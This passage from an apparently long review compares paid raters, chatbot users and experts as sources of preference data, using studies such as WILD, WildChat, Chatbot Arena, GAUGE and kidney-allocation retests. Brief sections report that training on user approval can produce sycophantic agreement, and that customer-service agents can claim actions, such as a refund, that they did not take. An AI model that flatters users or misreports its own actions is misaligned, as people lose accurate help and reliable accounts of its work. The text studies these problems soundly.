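The most direct comparison of the two groups as sources of training data comes from a game. Researchers had already paid 1,052 Mechanical Turk workers to act out characters in a medieval fantasy world called LIGHT, producing about 111,000 lines of dialogue. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, turned the same world into a free online game. Each player acted as one character and talked to an AI model playing another, for six turns each. An automated "dungeon master" awarded stars for good acting, and the stars counted towards a leaderboard. More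 than 13,000 players contributed about 231,000 lines to a training set called WILD.

Shuster and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on each source. The model picked its replies from a stock of existing lines instead of writing them. To test it, the researchers showed it part of a player's conversation and 20 possible next lines, then counted how often it picked the one the player had written, which random guessing would do 5% of the time.

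| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the worker dialogue | 80.63% |
| The same amount of player dialogue | 83.59% |
| All the player dialogue | 85.95% |
| As much worker dialogue as the same money would buy | About 77.5% |
| Both sources together | 87.2% |

Each line of player dialogue cost about a fifth as much as a line of worker dialogue, and the model needed only about 60% as many player lines to reach a score of 80.63%. Reaching that score with worker dialogue therefore cost over eight times as much.

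The most likely reason is that the test consisted of players' conversations. Players and workers talked about different things, even though the fantasy world was the same. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as workers did, "quest" 5.4 times as often, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and the abbreviation "ur" 93 times as often. Workers wrote more about fields, crops and the harvest. Shuster and colleagues suggest that players wanted excitement, while workers were more willing to discuss dry subjects. A model trained on workers' conversations therefore had fewer examples of what players tend to say.

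So the result doesn't show that players wrote better dialogue in general. When Shuster and colleagues added player dialogue to the worker dialogue, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.6% on players' conversations, but only from 87.1% to 87.7% on workers' conversations, or from 82.4% to 83.5% when those took place in unfamiliar locations. A developer whose customers resemble the players still has a good reason to prefer player data.

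The researchers also measured how often players chose to carry on after a conversation. Adding the first batch of player dialogue raised this rate modestly, by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. A larger model lowered it by 3.2 points, even though it made fewer mistakes. To find out why, they paid crowd workers to talk to a small and a large model. The workers gave the two almost identical overall ratings, 3.67 and 3.69, but marked the large model's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. Unlike the workers, players had no paid task to finish and could leave when they got bored. The overall rating did not reflect the fault that was driving them away.

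The cost figures include only advertising for the game, not the work of building it. Another product might need more advertising, and advertising would not attract players to a dull game. The models were also tiny by current standards, and they learned to imitate the next line of a conversation. None of the data were preference comparisons, so the eightfold saving may not carry over to training a reward model.

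### What people ask chatbots

Researchers can now study real requests on a much larger scale using public logs of chatbot use. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and collected just over a million between April 2023 and May 2024. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released another million from the website that hosts Chatbot Arena. Each collection came from just over 200,000 IP addresses.

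The most common requests differ greatly between the two logs. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, 62% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or help with writing, 14% for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and 7% for code. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and found that most concerned coding and software.

Part of the difference may come from the methods, since Zhao and colleagues used an automatic classifier with fixed categories, while Zheng and colleagues grouped similar prompts and had GPT-4 summarise each group. The websites also attracted different visitors. Zheng and colleagues attracted people by publishing model leaderboards, so many probably came to test the models. Zhao and colleagues also expected mostly technical users and warned that coding might be over-represented, but their sample contained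 little of it.

Repetition distorts both logs. Zheng and colleagues found clusters full of near-identical prompts that somebody had probably submitted with a script, and they caution that their topic shares may not reflect real use. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the same problem in a later, larger release of WildChat. Exact duplicates were removed first, and filtering out English conversations with heavily repeated wording then eliminated about three-quarters of the conversations. A developer who trained on the raw log would mostly be learning about a small number of requests.

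ChatGPT's own traffic is a better guide to ordinary use. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, only 4.2% of messages involved programming, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. A companion infographic, UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts practical guidance at around 29% of use, with tutoring alone at about 10%. Over the period studied, writing fell from 36% to 24% and searching for information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. Prompts collected even a year or two ago may therefore represent current users poorly. (The low figure for programming also leaves out people who code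 with other AI tools.)

Paid participants who choose their own tasks fall somewhere in between. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific and asked each to complete two tasks of their choice with a chatbot while noting their thoughts. The most common subjects were everyday ones such as business and finance, travel, food and lifestyle, at 8% to 10% each. Technology and software made up 5.3%, close to programming's share of ChatGPT use. Relationships made up 6.2%, about three times their share in ChatGPT, though the two studies define the category differently. Politics and elections made up 0.3%.

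Their conversations were also much longer, with a median of eight messages, counting both sides, compared with two in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Jin and colleagues present this as a strength because long exchanges make up a growing share of real use. However, their participants had ten minutes for each task and knew the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, which may have kept some of them talking after they had what they needed.

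### Length, language and offensive material

The next table compares real use with prompts that people wrote for a dataset. Lengths are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The last column gives the share of users' messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Average prompt | English | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
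| Anthropic's early data | Paid crowd workers | 19 tokens | 100% | No figure |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers following guidelines | 33 tokens | 56% | 0.5% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 tokens | 100% | 0.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a public website | 70 tokens | 78% | 3.1% |
| WildChat | Visitors to a public website | 296 tokens | 53% | 6.1% |

Real users generally wrote longer prompts than crowd workers or volunteers did. The WildChat average overstates the typical length because a few enormous prompts pull it up (the standard deviation is about 1,600 tokens). A user with a real problem may paste in a contract or a page of broken code, which a worker inventing a request wouldn't have. Dolly is an exception, since its expert authors wrote longer prompts than the typical LMSYS site visitor.

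The languages people write in depend more on how they were recruited than on whether they were paid. WildChat's users wrote a lot of Chinese and Russian, and some switched languages mid-prompt. OpenAssistant's volunteers and Community Alignment's paid annotators both wrote a lot in languages other than English.

The clearest difference is in offensive material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged WildChat users' messages more than ten times as often as OpenAssistant volunteers', and about 89% of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual. The true rate is probably higher, because a second tool flagged many messages that OpenAI's had missed, and Zhao and colleagues judged most of the ones they checked by hand to be toxic. At least one of the two tools flagged 10.5% of WildChat users' messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* reports 1.54 million toxic conversations out of about 4.7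 million in the later release, or roughly a third, although one toxic message is enough for a long conversation to be counted.

These rates don't describe chatbot users in general. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid elsewhere. A small number of users can also produce many of these requests. For example, 211 users sent one prompt, designed to make ChatGPT write explicit stories, 3,903 times. Still, a reward model trained on the politer datasets would have few such requests in its training data, and so little basis for scoring the answers to them.

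### When researchers suggest the subject

Written instructions can change what people talk about more than payment does. Zhang and colleagues told annotators for the Community Alignment dataset to talk to the model about "something important to you or that represents your values", and suggested work, religion, family, relationships, politics and culture. They took this wording from PRISM, so the instructions probably explain much of the difference in subject matter between PRISM and Chatbot Arena.

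In Community Alignment, instructions also steered some prompts away from controversial subjects. Before writing their own prompts, annotators judged answers to prompts from a prepared list of 1,146. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft these and told it to avoid subjects including politics, human rights, hate speech, and physical and mental health. The same annotators therefore supplied preferences about both deliberately uncontroversial requests and deliberately personal ones. The proportions of each reflect the project's design and don't measure how often these people would raise such subjects themselves.

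Even the example in a tutorial can influence what participants choose to do. Jin and colleagues' tutorial used planning a trip as its sample task, and "trip" became one of the most prominent words in participants' descriptions of what they had done. Some of them would have planned a trip anyway, but we can't tell how many without a comparison group that saw a different example.

Developers who want to learn about contested values will therefore find little material if they sample natural use. At the 0.3% rate in ThoughtTrace, only about 100 of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would concern politics. WildChat may contain more. Zhao and colleagues mention a considerable number of political questions, such as whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine, but don't give a share. Academic researchers can't get around the shortage, but a large company can, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion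 daily messages is nearly 50 million a day about relationships and personal reflection.

If developers instead ask paid participants for conversations about values, they get plenty, but these differ from the ones users start. A participant told to discuss religion might ask whether religion is good for society. A user is more likely to ask for help with a letter to a sister who has left the family's church. The user has to live with the consequences of the letter, and may want tact where the participant wanted a good argument. The participant's preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what the user needs.

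Everyday prompts partly solve this problem, because values also affect which answer people prefer to a request like "Help me talk to my mom", from Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey. But the respondents were judging answers to other people's questions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might have judged answers to their own questions by different criteria.

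## Users, paid raters and experts judging the same answers

When users and paid raters ask about different things, their verdicts may differ because of the questions rather than the people. The best comparisons therefore have different kinds of people judge the same answers. Many of these studies also include experts, a term that covers people with clinical training in one study and graduate students with a search engine and a few minutes per answer in another.

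### Chatbot Arena's voters and the fact-checkers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask anything, and two unnamed models answer. If visitors can't choose between the answers, they can click "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and its operators filter out conversations that name a model or company.

The operators then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer, and rank the models by score. They show visitors closely matched pairs of models more often than lopsided ones, because the outcome is less certain. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes per user. They expect most of these users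 to be hobbyists and researchers.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them, and checked the facts with outside sources such as a search engine. Each comparison took them three to five minutes on average. The table shows how often users agreed with each of two experts, and how often each group preferred GPT-4-Turbo.

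| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Users agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4-Turbo won, by users' votes | GPT-4-Turbo won, by experts' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer, where either choice is defensible. In three of the four cases, users agreed with an expert less often than the experts agreed with each other, and the researchers attribute this gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This is plausible, because people often ask about a subject because they don't know much about it, so they may not notice a wrong date, and few would spend five minutes checking.

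The agreement rates are weak evidence about how well users judge closely matched models, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponent in both match-ups. With ties excluded, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts on 82% to 89% of comparisons, which is more often than the actual users did in each of the four cases.

Users and experts both put the same model first, but its win rate over Llama was 81.2% with users and 89.4% with experts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.46 and 2.13, so the model's lead was about a third smaller with users. Users may have overlooked errors, but careless clicking would also shrink the lead, since it pulls every win rate towards 50%, so the win rates alone can't confirm that overlooked errors were the cause.

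### What a matching ranking can hide

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar check on the part of the site where visitors upload images and ask about them. Four PhD students labelled 516 comparisons drawn from across the model pairings, so the test did not depend on one model being far ahead. On 100 comparisons that three experts labelled, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures fell to 56% and 59%. Model scores fitted to the users' votes had a correlation of 0.88 with scores fitted to the experts' labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the two rankings of the models was 0.87.

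On this evidence users were nearly as good as experts, but the researchers asked these students only for their preferences and didn't ask them to check facts. The students and users would agree just as much if they overlooked the same errors or liked the same irrelevant features.

One such feature is length. Chou and colleagues added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the chance of choosing answer A depends on both the gap in skill, *d*, and the difference in style, *z*:

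P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + γz)))

γ measures how much a style feature sways voters. For length, it was 0.46 when users wanted a description of an image and 0.19 when they wanted help with homework. If two models were equally skilled, an answer one unit longer on the paper's scale of relative length would have a 61% chance of winning in the first case and 55% in the second. InternVL2 ranked highest among the open models, which the researchers attributed largely to its style rather than its capabilities.

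Two groups can rank models identically even when one group consistently misses a particular kind of error. Suppose users and experts compare models A and B on 100 prompts. A writes better, but invents a source in ten of its answers. The experts pick A 70 times. The users, who don't notice the invented sources, pick it 80 times. Both groups rank A first and they agree on 90 comparisons, but all ten disagreements involve an invented source. This matters little to a developer who only wants a leaderboard, but a reward model trained on the users' votes gets ten examples in which an answer with an invented source beats an honest one, and none in which it loses. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the users' errors all favor invented sources, and only random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample.

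Both validations are dated because they used models from 2023 and 2024, whose mistakes a graduate student could often find within minutes. Later models make subtler mistakes, so users probably miss a larger share of them, and experts may need more than a few minutes with a search engine to find them. Arena voting has also changed over time.

### Crowd workers and clinically trained raters

Raters can check a date more easily than they can judge whether an answer is good for the person who receives it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, examined this problem in emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

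The researchers distinguished soothing, reframing and endorsing. Suppose someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday out of spite. Telling them it is natural to feel hurt is soothing, suggesting that the sister may have been overwhelmed is reframing, and agreeing that she was being spiteful is endorsing. According to the two AI judges that scored nearly all the answers, both roles made the answers more soothing, but the "friend" endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the "therapist" did the opposite.

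To see whether ordinary people notice this, Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults through Prolific. Each read one post and its three answers, then filled in a simplified checklist of these behaviours. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme separately coded 60 of the same answers. Both trained raters found some form of endorsement in 30 instances. The crowd workers, judged by majority vote with about three per answer, caught only 18 of these (60%). They caught 86% of the instances of soothing and 67% of the instances of reframing. They rarely reported endorsement where both trained raters had found none.

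The crowd workers also rated the three versions about equally helpful, giving the default 2.73 out of 4, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. A developer with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer one role to another, even though the roles differed in how readily they took the writer's side.

The 60% figure comes from only 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two trained raters also had trouble judging endorsement, with a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 30 instances are the ones on which they agreed.

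It is also unclear how much harm the crowd workers missed. Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so they can't say whether endorsement left people worse off. They also accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate. The sister, for example, may have been spiteful. The crowd workers were also reading strangers' posts. Someone in distress might be even less likely to notice that a chatbot is simply agreeing, or might know that its agreement is justified. If users reward agreement, training on their approval can produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

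### Satisfying conversations that failed

In customer service, a program can often check whether a conversation achieved its purpose. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used such checks to test whether people can tell a successful conversation from a pleasant one. AI agents working for a shop and an airline dealt with simulated customers, each played by a language model. A largely automatic test then checked whether the agent had done what the customer needed, such as making the right change to a booking. Three paid lay raters, who didn't know the outcome, read 150 of the transcripts and scored them from 1 to 7 for satisfaction.

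The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfying, with a score of at least 5, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed. In the whole sample, 57.3% had failed, so the raters did about as well as someone picking 40 transcripts at random. Their scores for respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better.

The three raters still agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79), so they were consistently judging something other than whether the task had succeeded.

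The raters may have lacked the evidence they needed. An agent can write "I've issued your refund" without issuing it, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested AI judges on a larger set of conversations, of which 40.2% had failed. One judge saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed. Another judge saw neither and rated how the conversation felt, and 32.7% of the conversations it accepted had failed. The two judges also had different instructions, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole difference.

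The customers were simulated, so they couldn't check whether the refund had arrived. A real customer would eventually check, but probably long after clicking thumbs-up. The researchers found a similar problem in a small set of maths tutoring sessions rated by people, where 12 of the 31 sessions rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

### Dividing the judgment between experts and a crowd

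Developers can split the judgment of an answer into parts instead of asking one group for an overall verdict. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) does this for POLLUX, a test of how well language models write in Russian. Specialists wrote 2,100 prompts, ranging from literary pastiche to code, and seven models produced a total of 11,500 answers. Raters scored the answers on criteria drawn from a list of 66 and gave a written reason for each score. Most criteria used a scale of 0 to 2.

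POLLUX assigned different criteria to different raters. Two specialists in the relevant field, such as law or journalism, judged the criteria that applied only to that field or task. Editors and a crowd panel judged general qualities of the text. The crowd panel and one of the specialist panels judged serious violations and subjective impressions. Experts and crowd raters therefore judged some of the same answers on the same criteria. But the final scores average all the raters equally, so POLLUX is more useful as an example of how to divide the work than as evidence about which group judges better.

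Separate scores also show differences that an overall preference would hide. Answers written by people averaged 1.55, and answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, averaged 1.54. But on problem-solving, the human answers scored 1.70 and Claude's scored 1.07, and on advice, the human answers scored 1.52 and Claude's scored 1.71.

Martynov and colleagues report that scoring a whole answer with this method took about 50 minutes, while the Berkeley students spent three to five minutes on a comparison. The annotation took more than 24,000 hours and cost about $262,000, at an average of $10.73 an hour. Chatbot users wouldn't fill in a form like this for each answer, so developers can't expect this much detail from unpaid feedback.

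### What the person who asked knows

Users miss factual errors, but they know better than any expert what they meant. To measure how much this matters, researchers need both the user and an outsider to judge the same conversation.

*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) uses ratings from both users and experienced annotators. Members of the public chatted, unpaid, with a social chatbot on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when they finished. The annotators later read transcripts of some of these conversations, marked each of the chatbot's replies as appropriate or inappropriate, and then rated each conversation as a whole from 1 to 5.

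An annotator's average mark for individual replies had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' overall ratings, but only 0.16 with the users' own ratings. The annotators' marks therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in users' ratings of their conversations (the square of the correlation). A program that estimated how positive the users sounded did better, with a correlation of 0.38, or about 14% of the variation.

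So an outsider who judged every reply carefully learned very little about whether the user had enjoyed the conversation. This doesn't prove the users were right. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that the annotators could reread the transcript, while users may have forgotten the beginning of a spoken conversation. But the annotators, unlike the program, couldn't hear anyone's tone of voice. The 0.50 also makes the outsiders look better than they should, because it compares annotators' marks with annotators' ratings.

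The study also included 87 conversations with paid users, internal workers whose job was to probe the chatbot. They took the lead more than the public did. They left no ratings, so the study can't show whether payment changes how people rate a conversation they took part in. Unpaid users' reactions may be useful beyond their own conversations. A model trained on those reactions predicted annotators' marks on the paid users' conversations with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.23 for a model trained on annotators' marks, but the first model was trained on about twelve times as many conversations.

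Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, isolated the outside rater's disadvantage more cleanly, because they paid both the writers and the raters and recruited them from the same crowd-work platform. They asked 123 social media users to submit posts they had written in the past year and mark which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Six other people then read each of the 729 posts and tried to identify the emotions its author had expressed.

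For each emotion, the researchers compared the readers' majority verdict with the post author's label using kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance. Raw agreement would have been misleading because most emotions are absent from most posts, so a reader who never ticked "grief" would still agree with the author on nearly every post.

Suppose authors mark joy in 20% of their posts, and readers also mark it in 20%. If the readers were guessing, both would mark joy in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of posts and both would leave it out in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 82.4%, they beat chance by 14.4 percentage points out of a possible 32, so kappa is 14.4 / 32 = 0.45. In this example, the readers would have recognised 56% of the joyful posts. Li and colleagues' best kappa for any emotion was 0.45, and their worst was 0, which is no better than guessing.

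Averaged across emotions, readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions that authors had marked, while readers who differed on at least two of these traits found 24%. AI models found 50%, and when they named an emotion, they were about as likely to be right as the human readers. Matching raters to users by demographics would therefore recover only a little of what the readers missed.

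Some of the disagreement may come from the people who wrote the posts. They were labelling posts up to a year old, with 27 emotions to choose from, and may not have remembered exactly how they felt. Social media posts also differ from prompts, because someone who asks a chatbot for help usually wants it to understand and may explain more than they would in a post to friends. Still, InstructGPT's contractors had to make the same kind of guess when they worked out from a short prompt what a customer wanted.

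### Which questions each group can answer

Someone who asks a chatbot to write an appeal against a parking fine knows whether the letter describes what happened and sounds like them. A traffic lawyer can tell whether the regulation the letter cites exists and applies to the case, but neither knows yet whether the appeal will succeed.

The person who asked is the best judge of what they meant and whether an answer fits. In the Alexa and emotion studies, outsiders inferred this information poorly, even when they read carefully or resembled the user. But users can misremember a conversation, or like an answer that did not give them what they needed.

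Checking factual correctness takes knowledge, time and evidence. Payment alone doesn't provide these, since the raters in the customer-service study were paid and still couldn't identify the failures. An unpaid user who is a traffic lawyer would do better. Users can also judge reliably when an answer is easy to test, for example by running code.

We learn least from the studies about whether answers benefit users in the long term. Clinically trained raters can recognise patterns, such as endorsement, that worry them for theoretical reasons, but on the day both they and the user can only predict whether an answer will help. Finding out would require asking the user again weeks later or checking what happened.

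A single click combines answers to all three questions. If the driver prefers letter A and the lawyer prefers letter B, the preference data record a disagreement, but the two may have been answering different questions. A developer who averages their votes gets a compromise between how convincing a letter sounds and whether it is correct. It would be better to ask the driver about the story and the lawyer about the regulation.

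### Payment on its own

None of these comparisons separates the effect of payment from the effects of other differences between users and paid raters, and hardly any studies vary payment alone. The closest evidence comes from online experiments that recruit both volunteers and paid participants.

Many of the volunteers come from LabintheWild, a website that Reinecke and Gajos set up for unpaid, unsupervised experiments. People take part to see their own results and compare themselves with others. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used it alongside Mechanical Turk in experiments on nutrition. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI system. In one experiment, 185 of the 221 participants were paid workers. Participants learned more when the system explained the relevant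 fact and left them to decide than when they got no help and were told only whether they were right. The researchers then repeated the experiment with only volunteers and reached the same conclusions, with effects of similar size.

*Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* (Silva, Tracy and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison. The researchers gave the same kind of quiz about Wikipedia articles to 408 LabintheWild volunteers and 296 Prolific participants, who earned about $15 an hour. After adjusting for age, education, English proficiency and other factors, the paid participants scored about four percentage points lower on all three types of question. These differences could easily be due to chance (p-values of 0.13 to 0.17), although the paper's discussion treats the effect of the platform as significant. Silva and colleagues suggest that volunteers were interested from the start,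 whereas paid participants concentrated once they had learned what the task rewarded. They also cite earlier research in which volunteers were more attentive and gave more consistent responses.

Unlike these quizzes, preference judgments usually have no right answers. *Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (2017) compared how those two incentives affect the reliability of subjective data. Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, studied a task closer to comparing chatbot answers. Participants watched pairs of videos of an animated character and chose the one whose gestures looked more human. The researchers tested 24 people in a laboratory, 24 on Prolific and 24 on Mechanical Turk, and found no difference between the groups in their preferences or their reliability. The laboratory participants received a cinema ticket worth about as much as the online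 workers' pay, so the experiment varied the setting but not the value of the payment. Groups of 24 are also too small to rule out a modest difference.

On this evidence, payment alone probably doesn't make people much worse at a short task with clear instructions. The same evidence is a weaker guide to chatbot feedback, because LabintheWild volunteers came to take a test and wanted to do well, while a chatbot user wants an answer and may find the rating buttons a nuisance.

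A better experiment would show two answers to people who had just asked a chatbot a question of their own, and offer a random half of them a small fee for choosing one. Both halves would have the same reasons for asking and the same instructions. The researchers would also have to count how many people in each half declined to choose, since a fee might bring in users who normally don't rate answers.

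## Asking the same person again

Researchers rarely ask the same person to judge the same item twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

### Choosing between kidney patients

The most thorough retest used the same kind of pairwise choice, though it didn't involve chatbots. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) paid people on Prolific to decide which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they stood to gain, how many dependents they had and, in one study, how long they had been waiting.

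Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

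The researchers defined stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice. Someone who picked Patient A eight times out of ten was 80% stable. The measure can't fall below 50%, and it somewhat overstates stability because whichever patient a person picked more often counts as their preferred one. Even a person who flipped a coin each time would average about 62% over ten repeats.

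When nearly all participants agreed on who should get the kidney, average stability was at least 99%. For the four pairs that divided participants, it was between 86% and 90%, so people went against their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

This contrast is good evidence against carelessness. The easy and difficult pairs appeared in the same sessions, mixed in with dozens of others, so people who weren't reading would have changed their answers to the easy ones too. Slips of the mouse don't explain the changes either, because participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. People also weren't rushing. They averaged 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice on a difficult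 pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it.

The best predictor of a changed answer was how similarly the participant valued the two patients. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, with patients in place of chatbot answers. A patient's score was a weighted sum of features such as years of life gained and years of waiting. On the difficult pairs, the smaller the gap between the two scores, the less stable the person's choice (a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability). The Bradley-Terry model predicts this because its formula makes choices less certain as the gap shrinks.

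Close calls are also the most useful questions. If one patient is better off on every count, the choice doesn't show whether five more years of life outweigh two more years of waiting. So people are least likely to repeat the answers that best show how they weigh one thing against another.

### Does the person's reasoning change?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because each model learned from only 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models trained on different sessions from the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of pairs.

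The researchers conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. That is possible, but random errors would also make the models differ, even if the person weighed the features the same way every time. The invented participants' rule may also have been easier to learn than a real person's judgment, because it used one feature at a time.

Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of their sessions, and the extra data would have made those models less noisy.

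In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These 404 changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, again more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person tended to agree less when more time separated the sessions, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

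The researchers then divided participants by how stable their answers and their models were. The 147 people who were stable on both measures gradually relied on fewer features. This could mean they got tired and stopped considering everything, or they worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should trust the early answers in the first case and the later ones in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which case it is.

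Another 153 people were unsteady on both measures. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steady one. In three of four tests, its error rate for the unsteady group also rose as people answered more questions after the ones it was trained on. If the same is true of chatbot feedback, a model personalised to such a user would start out less accurate and could get worse within days.

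### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The kidney participants seem to have had views about easy cases, but people also answer questions when they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

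A constructed preference, which a person forms when asked, has a stronger basis, but different wording can produce a different judgment. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of response and illustrate all four with cases from PRISM in which one person gave the same answer different scores out of 100.

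| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
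| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Different tests have been proposed for different failures. Showing the same item again later should expose non-attitudes, and rewording it without changing its meaning should expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two answers should catch people who click without reading. Asking several questions about the same value shows whether a person has a coherent position on it.

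The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight. Constructed preferences may still contain some information, but developers should ask better questions, such as requesting separate ratings for accuracy and tact. To reduce artifacts, they should write clearer instructions or improve screening.

### How much the 44 cases show

The table contains 44 cases, in which the two scores differ by 35 points on average. These cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose them for being inconsistent. They began with pairs of similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, then kept those with the same prompt, answer and model. They don't report how many identical items received similar scores, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.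 The cases also aren't all independent, since three scores for one greeting can produce as many as three pairs.

The paper gives a broader rate for PRISM, where 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But 71 of those 136 pairs dropped out once the researchers required the prompt and the answer to match. Nearly all of the 71 dropped out because the answers were different, and raters are supposed to give different answers different scores.

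Even an identical answer may deserve a different score depending on the answers shown with it. PRISM's participants scored each answer alongside others to the same message, so a plain greeting might get 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a warmer one. A score of 10 is harder to explain this way, but a change of 20 or 30 points could easily reflect the other answers.

The labels also depend partly on the researchers' judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores, and as a constructed preference when they could see more than one reasonable way to judge the answer. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk non-attitudes, which isn't surprising given their definition. They accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that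 a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

### Harm ratings

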